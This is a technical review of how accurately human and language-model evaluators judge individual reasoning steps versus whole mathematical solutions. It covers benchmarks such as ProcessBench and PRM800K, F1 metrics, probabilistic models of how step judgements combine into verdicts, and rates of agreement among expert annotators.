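# Evaluator accuracy on single reasoning steps compared with whole solutions

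## Steps, whole solutions and what it means to judge them accurately

An evaluator is a person or model that judges written reasoning; the literature also uses "verifier", "judge" and "critic". An evaluator can judge each step separately or give one verdict on the whole solution. Teachers and referees do both, and so do the language models that developers now use to check the reasoning of other language models. Researchers want to know which method catches more errors, how often each flags correct work as wrong, and which errors a step-by-step check misses. They have mostly studied this in mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is correct.

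### A worked example

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions that language models had written to mathematics problems and asked experts to mark the earliest error in each. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model's solution, slightly shortened, runs:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
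3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

That leads to n = 28, which is wrong. The third step omits the minus sign from the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the identity for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given the right answer, 152.

The fourth step is true because cosine is even, so an evaluator who saw only that line would have to pass it. But the third step has already taken the solution in the wrong direction.

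Checking the answer shows that 28 is wrong, since cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos 28° is about +0.88. The check doesn't show where the error is, because a mistake in the reduction to 208° could also have produced a wrong answer. Finding the error requires reading the steps. Zheng and colleagues print a critique by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which located the error by testing the suspect identity at θ = 30°, where cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2.

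### Errors and what follows from them

A step is one unit of a written solution, usually a line or a short paragraph. The whole solution is all the steps, plus the final answer if there is one. The first error is the earliest incorrect step, and a carried-forward error is a step that follows validly from an earlier wrong one.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call this last kind an "accumulation error". They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it, and an accumulation error as a step that is logically valid but has at least one incorrect premise. The fourth cosine step fits this definition slightly awkwardly, because cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true regardless of the earlier steps. The mistake it carries forward is the supposed connection with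 cos 568°, and the answer 28 relies on that connection too.

Researchers label such steps in incompatible ways. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error, because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) likewise trains its step-scoring model only up to the first incorrect step, and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) ignores all later ones. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) labels each step by whether "the steps so far are correct", so every step after the first mistake counts as incorrect, even if its own logic is sound. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of answers to recent olympiad-level problems, marks a later step wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake. An evaluator who passed "cosine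 is even" would therefore be wrong under Uesato and colleagues' convention, probably wrong under *Hard2Verify*'s, and not scored on that step under Zheng and colleagues'.

Judging a step "correct" also requires a standard. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to look for a "major mistake", a step that states something incorrect or that one would have to undo before reaching the right solution. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label for steps that are technically valid but misleading or unpromising. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates validity (the step contains no error) from utility (the step contributes to reaching the right answer). The evenness step is valid but has no utility at that point in the solution.

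### Where one step ends

Solutions have no fixed division into steps. Most researchers divide them at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), but models differ in how they use blank lines. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions were split into short, logically incomplete pieces and others ran together in long paragraphs, so they had a language model re-divide all of them. The model altered the wording in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they discarded the solutions whose final answers had changed. *Reasoning Jury* rejects this method, because a model may divide the same text differently between runs and may also edit it, and instead cuts at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. There is little evidence on which unit is best. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which itself cuts at blank lines, concedes that empirical validation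 of such choices "remains limited".

How a solution is divided into steps affects every score. Suppose somebody splits the third cosine step into three lines: the false identity, its application to 208°, and the subtraction that gives −28°. The first line is now the faulty step, and the other two carry its error forward. An evaluator who objects at the second line has understood the fault but still places the first error one line too late. More steps also give an evaluator more chances to flag an error in a sound solution. If somebody instead merges the whole solution into a single step, judging the step is the same as judging the solution.

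The share of correct steps can differ greatly from the share of correct solutions, even when the way solutions are divided into steps stays the same. In *Hard2Verify*, more than half of the steps that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

### What one asks and what one shows

The term "step-level evaluation" covers two choices that an experimenter can make separately. The first is whether to ask the evaluator for a label on every step, the position of the first error, or a single verdict. The second is how much to show the evaluator, such as one step alone, the step with its premises, everything up to that step, or the full text.

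Published set-ups combine these in various ways. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), compares two of the combinations in the table. The process reward model in the last row is trained to score each step.

| Set-up | What the evaluator must give | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, prompted models | First error | Full text |
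| Pandit and colleagues, step task | A label on every step | Full text |
| Tyen and colleagues, whole-trace prompt | First error | Full text |
| Tyen and colleagues, step prompt | Yes or no on one step | Everything up to and including that step |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, baseline | Type of error, if any, in one step | Everything up to and including that step |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, premise method | Whether one step contains an error | The step alone, then the step with its premises |
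| Lightman and colleagues, process reward model | A score for each step | Everything up to and including that step |

In the last row, text after a step cannot influence that step's score, even though the model processes the entire solution in one pass. A language model of this type processes text from left to right, and it gives each score right after the last word of the step.

Tyen and colleagues' two prompts differ in both the question asked and the text shown to the evaluator, so a difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to either change alone. Pandit and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the question, because they keep the text fixed and ask for either step labels or the first error. Mukherjee and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the text shown, but their two methods also ask different questions. The baseline chooses among four categories at once,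 while the premise method asks separately about arithmetic and logic and then works out which errors were carried forward.

It is not obvious in advance whether evaluators judge a step better with less context or more. Mukherjee and colleagues cut the context because irrelevant text distracts language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, want to add the next step, because a mistake can look plausible where it occurs and become apparent only from its consequences. The cosine error is visible where it occurs, because the identity is plainly false.

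### Detection, false alarms and the several meanings of F1

The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the evaluator flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. An item can be a step or a solution. Writing D for the first rate and A for the second, the accuracy on sound items is 1 − A, and the two usual summary scores are

balanced accuracy = (D + (1 − A)) / 2

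balanced F1 = 2 × D × (1 − A) / (D + (1 − A)).

These are the arithmetic and harmonic means of the same two accuracies. The difference matters when one accuracy is very low. In an invented example, two evaluators judge 100 solutions, 60 flawed and 40 sound. The first evaluator is fairly careful, and the second accepts nearly everything.

| | Careful evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions: flagged / accepted | 45 / 15 | 6 / 54 |
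| Sound solutions: flagged / accepted | 8 / 32 | 0 / 40 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 55% |
| Balanced F1 | 77.4% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary F1, "contains an error" as positive | 79.6% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary F1, "correct" as positive | 73.6% | 59.7% |

The balanced F1 of 18% shows more clearly than the balanced accuracy of 55%, which looks merely mediocre, that this evaluator is nearly useless for finding errors. Real cases are more extreme. On the first-error task of *Hard2Verify*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% and a balanced F1 of 2.5%, which together imply about 98% accuracy on sound solutions and about 1% on flawed ones.

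Plain accuracy would be a worse measure than either balanced accuracy or balanced F1, because it depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions. For most of their tasks, Tyen and colleagues chose 255 solutions with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. An evaluator that rejected every solution would be right about the answer 85% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its balanced F1 would be zero.

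Zheng and colleagues call balanced F1 simply "F1", which can be confused with ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of positive items found). Ordinary F1 depends on which class is treated as positive, so the lenient evaluator scores either 18% or 60% on the same decisions, as the last two rows of the table show.

Papers differ on whether they count "correct" or "error" as the positive class. Pandit and colleagues count "correct" as positive, as do Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, so their "true positive rate" is the accuracy on sound items and their "true negative rate" is the detection rate. *VeryTrace* (2026) instead reports precision, recall and F1 for error detection, with a recall of 0.903 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. A true positive rate of 95% can therefore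 mean either that the evaluator catches nearly all errors or that it accepts nearly all sound work, which it could do by accepting everything. *PRMBench* (2025), another benchmark for step-scoring models, uses a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores, one for each class.

First-error tests give credit on a flawed solution only if the evaluator identifies the right step. The headline score therefore counts accepting a flawed solution and rejecting it at the wrong step as the same failure, but Zhou and colleagues separate the two. If the careful evaluator in the table located the error in only 30 of the 45 flawed solutions it rejected, its accuracy on flawed solutions would drop from 75% to 50% and its balanced F1 to 61.5%, even though it rejected the same solutions.

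GPT-5's results on *Hard2Verify* show how much a score depends on what is measured. GPT-5 reaches a balanced F1 of 85.8% on individual step labels. It scores 89.5% on whole solutions when a solution is rejected if any of its steps is rejected, and 75.7% on identifying the first error from the step labels. A claim that a model is "90% accurate" or "76% accurate" at checking proofs is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these tasks was scored.

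### Whether a verdict amounts to finding the first mistake

Judging single steps and judging whole solutions are arguably the same task. Lightman and colleagues remark that, without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct is equivalent to finding its first mistake. The judge has to check the steps of a proof until one fails or all have been found to hold. Their point concerns labelling effort, since marking the first error should take people about as much work as giving a verdict.

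This seems right for an ideal reader who starts at the top and misses nothing, at least where every fault sits in some step. Real readers can also judge a solution in other ways. With the cosine problem, they can compare signs. With a proof, they may know that the result is false, or see that the method could never deliver it, well before they can point to a faulty line. Tyen and colleagues allow that predicting whether an answer is right may be easier than pinpointing the error. During the annotation of *ProcessBench*, experts marked every step as correct in a few solutions, under 1%, whose final answers disagreed with the reference. Zheng and colleagues discarded those solutions. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but if they were right, the experts could not find the errors that led to the wrong answers.

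People also do not necessarily read in order. In the user study from *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants diagnosing a model's reasoning first asked whether its plan was reasonable, others went to the key assumptions or results, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. These are self-reported habits, not counts of errors caught. Still, a reader who starts with the plan may notice a missing case that no single line reveals, but may miss a dropped minus sign that a line-by-line check would have caught.

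## How judgements of steps add up to a verdict on the solution

An evaluator who has judged every step still needs a rule for turning those judgements into a verdict on the solution. The usual rule is to reject the solution if any step looks wrong, as Pandit and colleagues do in *Hard2Verify*. Lightman and colleagues used this rule to produce training labels, counting a solution as correct only if their large model gave every step at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A verdict computed from step judgements is a derived verdict. For simple probabilistic reasons, it can be far less accurate than the step judgements behind it.

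### A model with one flawed step

Suppose a solution has n steps, of which at most one is flawed. The evaluator flags a flawed step with probability s and a sound step with probability f, and its judgements are independent.

A sound solution gets through only if the evaluator flags none of its steps:

P(accept a sound solution) = (1 − f)^n

A flawed solution gets through only if the evaluator misses the flaw and also raises no false alarm on the other n − 1 steps:

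P(reject a flawed solution) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − f)^(n−1)

Now let the flaw be at step k, and let the evaluator report the first step it flags. To name the right step it must pass the k − 1 sound steps before the flaw and then catch the flaw:

P(name the right step) = s(1 − f)^(k−1)

An evaluator with s = 0.8 and f = 0.03 sounds fairly good. It gives these results:

| | 10 steps, flaw at step 5 | 50 steps, flaw at step 25 |
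|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions accepted | 74% | 22% |
| Flawed solutions rejected | 85% | 96% |
| Flawed solutions rejected at the right step | 71% | 39% |

The evaluator catches errors equally well at either length, flagging the flawed step 80% of the time. It rejects 96% of flawed fifty-step solutions because in another 16% it misses the flaw but objects to a sound step. Such false alarms also make it reject 78% of sound fifty-step solutions. To accept 90% of those, it would need a false-alarm rate f of about 0.2%, or one false alarm in roughly 475 sound steps.

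An evaluator can be accurate on steps and still give poor verdicts on whole solutions. This evaluator correctly judges about 97% of the steps in a flawed fifty-step solution. Its balanced F1 is 88% on steps but only 36% on fifty-step solutions.

An evaluator can also reach the right verdict by flagging the wrong step. In the fifty-step case, it flags a sound step before reaching the flaw 52% of the time. Counting only verdicts scores all of these as successes, which is harmless if the solution will be discarded but a nuisance if someone has to repair it.

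Subtracting the false alarm rate on solutions from the detection rate gives a compact measure of how well the derived verdict separates flawed solutions from sound ones:

(s − f)(1 − f)^(n−1)

This is 0.77 for a single step, 0.59 for ten steps and 0.17 for fifty. Raising s increases it by the same proportion at any length, whereas the reduction from f compounds with every step.

In the present model, however, rejections become less reliable as solutions get longer, while acceptances do not. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, gives a formula for the odds that an accepted answer is correct when a check's errors are independent of how the answer came about. It multiplies the odds before the check by the rate at which the check accepts correct answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the present model that ratio is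 (1 − f)/(1 − s), or 4.85, whatever the number of steps n. If half of all solutions are sound, 83% of the accepted ones are sound at both ten and fifty steps. But while 76% of the rejected ten-step solutions contain an error, only 55% of the rejected fifty-step ones do. This evaluator could therefore still be useful on long solutions to someone willing to discard sound ones.

The same effect occurs outside mathematics. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check whether a cited publication exists by looking it up in several databases. The models tended to flag a reference if any one database had no match. With up to five lookups, they caught 97–99% of the fabricated references and had a false alarm rate of 43–48%, while a conservative rule-based checker caught 82% and had a false alarm rate of 5%. The paper attributes the rise in false alarms to the rule for combining the lookups,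 since the underlying model stayed the same.

### Comparing two methods fairly

Any evaluator can catch more errors by rejecting more often. Zhou and colleagues use "strictness" to mean an evaluator's general tendency to reject. Two methods can differ in strictness yet be equally able to tell good reasoning from bad.

Suppose a whole-solution evaluator catches 70% of flawed ten-step solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The step checker in the table catches 85% and wrongly rejects 26%. To tell which is better, we have to raise the step checker's threshold for flagging until it also rejects 10% of sound solutions, which lowers f to about 1%. The higher threshold also makes it miss more real errors, so s falls. The step checker is better if s falls to 0.75, where it catches 77% of flawed solutions, but worse if s falls to 0.65, where it catches 68%.

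The best practice is to vary the strictness of both methods and compare the whole curves. For example, in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) plot precision against recall as the number of runs increases, both for their method, which rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one, and for a model that judges the original text.

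*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives only one result per method, but that still allows a crude comparison. GPT-5-mini checked 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. A single check of the whole proof accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions and caught about 66% of the flawed ones, a figure implied by the paper's balanced F1 score. The paper's "progressive" method checks the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and rejects the proof if any check flags an error. It accepted 85.0% of the correct solutions and caught 81.6% of the flawed ones.

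Part of that rise could be achieved by rejecting more proofs at random. Randomly rejecting another 7% of the proofs that the single check accepted would match the progressive method's false alarm rate and bring detection to about 69%. The remaining 13 percentage points look like a real gain in telling correct proofs from flawed ones. However, a stricter version of the single check would presumably also beat random rejection, by an amount that can't be estimated from two results.

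### Mistakes that cluster in some solutions

The model's least plausible assumption is that judgements of different steps are independent. An evaluator who finds one step of an unfamiliar method suspicious will probably suspect the next one too.

The evaluator accepts more sound solutions if its false alarms cluster in some solutions. Suppose f is 0.5% in half of all solutions and 5.5% in the other half, so that the average is still 3%. The evaluator then accepts 42% of sound fifty-step solutions instead of 22%. In the extreme case, where it flags every step in 3% of solutions and nothing in the rest, it accepts 97% of sound solutions of any length. Clustering also means that fewer flawed solutions are rejected because of a false alarm. With the two equal groups, the rejection rate for flawed fifty-step solutions falls from 96% to 92%, but the verdict is still more informative overall.

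Real evaluators seem to do better than the independent model predicts. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 had a false alarm rate of 5.7% on steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept about 58% of sound solutions of average length, but it accepted 86% of the sound solutions. Its mistakes may cluster in certain solutions, sound solutions may be shorter than average, or most of its false alarms may occur in solutions that do contain an error.

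Direct evidence on whether errors cluster within a solution is harder to find. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) comes closest. It examines one verifier's judgements of several answers to the same problem (GRPO is a training method that samples answers in such groups). It finds that the errors tend to occur together, but it can't establish whether this is because the verifier repeats its mistakes or because the problems differ in difficulty. This distinction may not matter much for predicting derived verdicts, since either cause would put the false alarms in the same solutions, but it matters for anyone trying to correct the errors.

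### More than one flawed step

With m flawed steps the evaluator has m chances to catch something, and the rejection rate becomes

1 − (1 − s)^m (1 − f)^(n−m).

When three of the ten steps are flawed, the evaluator with s = 0.8 rejects 99% of solutions instead of 85%. Its chance of naming the first flawed step doesn't change, because later errors don't affect it. A weaker evaluator, with s = 0.4 and no false alarms, would reject 78% of such solutions but name the first error in only 40% of all such solutions.

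Under a labelling convention like *Hard2Verify*'s, which counts carried-forward errors as wrong, one early error can make half a page of steps incorrect. The extra chances to catch the error raise the detection rate less than the formula implies. An evaluator that accepted a false identity at step three will probably accept the lines that use it, for the same reason. If it misses the later incorrect steps whenever it misses the first incorrect one, the detection rate falls back to s, plus whatever false alarms add.

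### Checking the flags before rejecting

An evaluator can also check each flagged step again and reject the solution only if it upholds the objection. Suppose it upholds 95% of correct objections and 20% of false ones, and the second check is independent of the first. Then s falls from 0.8 to 0.76, and f falls from 3% to 0.6%. On fifty-step solutions, the evaluator now accepts 74% of the sound ones instead of 22%. It rejects 82% of the flawed ones instead of 96%, but when the flaw is at step 25, it identifies that step 66% of the time, up from 39%. The gain is smaller on ten-step solutions because there were fewer false alarms to remove.

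Some published systems review objections before counting them against a solution. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a verifier that checks a solution step by step and reports the problems it finds. A review of the report then removes issues that aren't real. In Barkallah and colleagues' method, another model, the "calibrator", receives all the objections and a description of how strict to be, then gives the verdict. It can disregard a typo that the check of a single module flagged.

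Apparent false alarms can also turn out to be correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed by hand a sample of their method's objections to proofs labelled correct in the benchmark. For GPT-5, nine of the 20 objections identified critical errors that the graders had missed, nine were minor and two were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The researchers were judging their own method, and they didn't examine its apparent successes in the same way. Still, f has to be as low as 0.2% for long solutions, and if human labels contain errors at anything like that rate, a benchmark can't show whether an evaluator has reached it.

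Some systems repair flagged steps instead of rejecting the solution. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a model for this. Let p be the chance that a step is correct as first written, c the chance that the checker catches a wrong step, and r the chance that the repair then works. Let f again be the false alarm rate, and b the chance that "repairing" a sound step breaks it. Each step then ends up correct with probability

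p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

and the chance that all n steps end up correct is this number to the power n. Checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. With p = 0.95, c = 0.8, r = 0.75, f = 0.03 and b = 0.5, the share of ten-step tasks that come out right rises from 60% to 71%. A false alarm costs less here than under the reject-on-any-flag rule, because it does harm only when the repair breaks something.

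### Repeating the whole check

A common way to catch more errors is to run the evaluator several times and reject the solution if any run flags an error. If the runs are independent, three passes over a ten-step solution give as many opportunities for false alarms as one pass over thirty steps. With three passes, the evaluator with s = 0.8 and f = 0.03 would reject nearly all flawed ten-step solutions but accept only 40% of sound ones, down from 74%. Barkallah and colleagues note of their own runs that adding more can only add flags, so recall tends to rise and precision to fall.

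Pandit and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that majority voting did almost nothing, although in theory it offers a better trade-off. If three independent passes voted on each step, s would rise to 0.90 and f would fall to about 0.26%, which would raise acceptance of sound fifty-step solutions from 22% to 88%.

One likely reason is that a majority vote usually misses any error that the evaluator notices less than half the time. If each pass has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle gap, at least one of five independent passes will spot it in 83% of cases, but a majority will do so in only 16%. Huang and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why rejecting on any flag works better. The other likely reason is that an evaluator tends to repeat its mistakes, and averaging reduces random variation but not shared bias. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations instead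 of using one raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes how such repetition affects a system that returns an answer only if every pass accepts it. Each wrong answer has its own probability of being accepted on a pass. The errors that survive the early passes are mostly those with a high probability of acceptance, so later passes catch a smaller and smaller share of the remaining errors. In Han's example, half of the answers are correct, each pass catches 70% of errors on average, and no correct answers are rejected. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3.

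| Passes | Accepted answers that are correct, if independent | With correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Errors that the evaluator can never detect limit how reliable the accepted answers can become. If half of the answers are correct and a tenth of the errors are undetectable, no number of passes can make more than 91% of the accepted answers correct. If the evaluator also raises false alarms, extra passes can make the accepted answers less reliable. Han shows that this eventually happens if sound answers that almost always pass are rarer than errors that almost always pass. The paper's experiments use synthetic data, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how large these effects are for a real evaluator.

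Han's remedy is to vary the evaluators, for example with a different model or an external tool. Evidence is mixed on whether a different model is enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews of different kinds, one of them by a second model, found 56.7% of the planted errors, more than two reviews of the same kind. But the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and the pairing they highlight was among the better ones available. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family or prompt style doesn't remove the shared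 errors.

### Product, minimum and other ways to combine scores

A process reward model gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and these scores can be combined into one number in several ways. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate and independent. Taking the minimum is closer to the rule that rejects a solution if any step is flagged, since the minimum falls below a threshold exactly when at least one step's score does. *VersaPRM* (2025) also considers the average and the last step's score, and others use the geometric mean, which is the product adjusted for the number of steps.

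The choice can reverse a ranking. Take a ten-step solution with one dubious step in the middle, and a fifty-step solution with no step in particular doubt:

| Rule | Ten steps: one at 0.30, nine at 0.99 | Fifty steps, all at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The product ranks the short solution higher, despite its dubious step, because fifty slightly uncertain steps lower the product more than one very uncertain step does. This ranking is right if errors in different steps are independent and each score is an accurate probability that its step is correct. If the model gives about 0.97 to any step where it detects no error, the product mostly measures length.

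Lightman and colleagues noticed this slight bias against longer solutions, but it hardly affected their results. When their model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as wrong, the minimum did better by 0.4 points. The candidates all answered the same problem, so their lengths may not have differed enough for the bias to matter.

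Pengfei Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested the rules by deleting a step from one candidate solution and putting the shortened version into a pool of 32. The chosen solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scoring model and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The product's rate of change was also about 10 points higher than the minimum's and 13 points higher than the last step's. Zheng reports detailed accuracy on the unedited pools for only one scoring model, a Qwen model. With that model, the product and the geometric mean led to different choices on 216 of 500 competition problems, but the chosen solutions were correct on 372 and 369 of the 500, so scoring by final answers would have hidden nearly all of that disagreement.

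## What human labelling of steps has shown

The examples in the last section used invented rates for catching errors and raising false alarms. Measuring real rates requires trustworthy labels, which for mathematics written in ordinary language come from people. Several groups have paid people to label the steps of thousands of solutions, mostly to train or test models. The records of this work also show how well people judge steps, although nearly all of the labellers had help that an ordinary reader lacks.

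### PRM800K and the steps that went nowhere

The largest collection is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues used to train their process reward model. Labellers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers. They marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. A negative label can therefore mark either a false step or a true one that the labeller found unreasonable.

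The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and the researchers kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. The excluded quarter isn't a failure rate, because it includes labels from quality-control questions as well as from tasks that the labeller could not complete.

To join the main phase, labellers had to complete 30 test questions and agree at least 75% of the time with the researchers, who had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. This was an entry requirement, not a measurement of accuracy, and 30 questions can screen labellers only roughly. If each question counts once, a labeller whose long-run agreement rate is 70% would still pass about 28% of the time. The researchers kept mixing 10 to 20 test problems into each round of work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

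Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues thought that a reference solution would bias people towards one route, while the answer could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. In the main phase, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and only 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer. A labeller who compared a solution's answer with the correct one therefore usually knew that the solution contained a mistake. This makes PRM800K weak evidence about how often people notice an error unprompted or object to a sound solution.

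In an earlier phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point. The solution continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. If every option was negative, labellers could write a step themselves. About 85% of these solutions ended correctly, even though only 59% of the labelled steps were correct, presumably because the rejected options never entered the solution. But many solutions were long series of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. Labels of correct and incorrect can't capture this problem, because an evaluator who rejects a solution only when some step is wrong would never reject one of these.

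For the main phase, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and ended each task at the first negative step. This saved the labellers a lot of tedious work, but it also means the main phase has no data on how people judge the steps after an error.

### How often experts agree on the first error

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. The annotators only had to find the earliest error in a finished solution, not solve the problem themselves. Even so, they hesitated over steps when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, which hurt both speed and quality. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had chosen not to do, but still told them to check every step. The hesitation suggests that even experts don't judge hard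 steps purely one at a time, and that it helps them to know where the argument should be going.

Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three people had given the same answer. The table covers the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

| Problem set | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: five annotators needed | Sound: first three agreed |
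|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Annotators agree less often as the problems get harder, and much less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones. Part of that gap comes from the task, because three annotators agree on a sound solution if none of them finds an error, but on a flawed Omni-MATH solution they must all pick the same step from an average of 8.6. These figures don't distinguish annotators who missed the error from those who placed it at a different step.

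Zheng and colleagues also left out the hardest cases. They discarded any solution on which no three of five annotators agreed, and lost about 30% of all solutions during annotation. The first three annotators agreed on 66% of the 3,400 remaining solutions, but on only about 46% when the discarded solutions are included.

The discarded solutions probably weren't a random sample. If each annotator had independently given the majority answer 61% of the time on every solution, about 30% of solutions would have failed to get three matching answers out of five, which is close to the actual share. But the first three annotators would have agreed on only 32% of the kept solutions, and they actually agreed on 66%. That fits better with a mixture, in which experts label most solutions easily and remain divided on a sizeable minority. Removing that minority makes the labels more reliable, but it also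 makes the benchmark easier than the annotators' original task. A model's score on the benchmark doesn't measure how well it handles the solutions that divide experts.

### Errors behind right answers

*ProcessBench* also allows a comparison between reading the steps and checking only the final answer. Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers from each problem set. Annotators read both kinds and found an error in many of the solutions with right answers.

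| Problem set | Right-answer solutions with an error | Flawed solutions that an answer check catches |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% (7 of 200) | 97% |
| MATH | 18.8% (94 of 500) | 84% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% (161 of 500) | 76% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% (259 of 500) | 66% |

The last column can be calculated from the counts because every wrong-answer solution in the benchmark contains a marked error. Its values depend on the benchmark's even split between right and wrong answers. For a model that usually gets the right answer, an answer check would catch a smaller share of its flawed solutions.

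The Omni-MATH figure may include solutions that are incomplete rather than false, because annotators counted missing conditions and missing justifications as errors. The discarded solutions add more uncertainty. If the researchers discarded 30% of the right-answer solutions in this set, the true share with an error could be anywhere from 36% to 66%. Even at 36%, checking only final answers would miss errors in more than a third of the right-answer solutions to these hard problems.

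Stronger models have the same problem, to varying degrees. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had human judges grade the reasoning in solutions that reached the right final answer to recent competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Zheng and colleagues, who studied older open models, found none that stood out from the others.

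In programming, too, an explanation can reach the right verdict and still contain flaws. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), annotators reviewed GPT-4's explanations of why a program did or didn't solve a given problem. They found issues in 323 of the 648 explanations that reached the right verdict. Some prompts specified which verdict GPT-4 should defend, which may have encouraged bad arguments.

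The reverse case, a wrong final answer with no step that the annotators faulted, was rare in *ProcessBench* (under 1%), but an expert reading alone, without the answer, could miss a far higher share of errors. The annotators had the reference answer and solution, so they could see that the result was wrong and look for where the two solutions diverged. The figure also reflects the judgment that three annotators agreed on, so it leaves out a miss by one annotator if three others found the error. It also leaves out missed errors in solutions with correct final answers.

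### Agreement on steps and on whole proofs

For most of their corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues asked for a single verdict on a complete proof. Their 13 judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their countries' selection for it. They graded 5,062 proofs by language models, and two judges graded about a tenth of these. The two agreed on 90.4%. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, then

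(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

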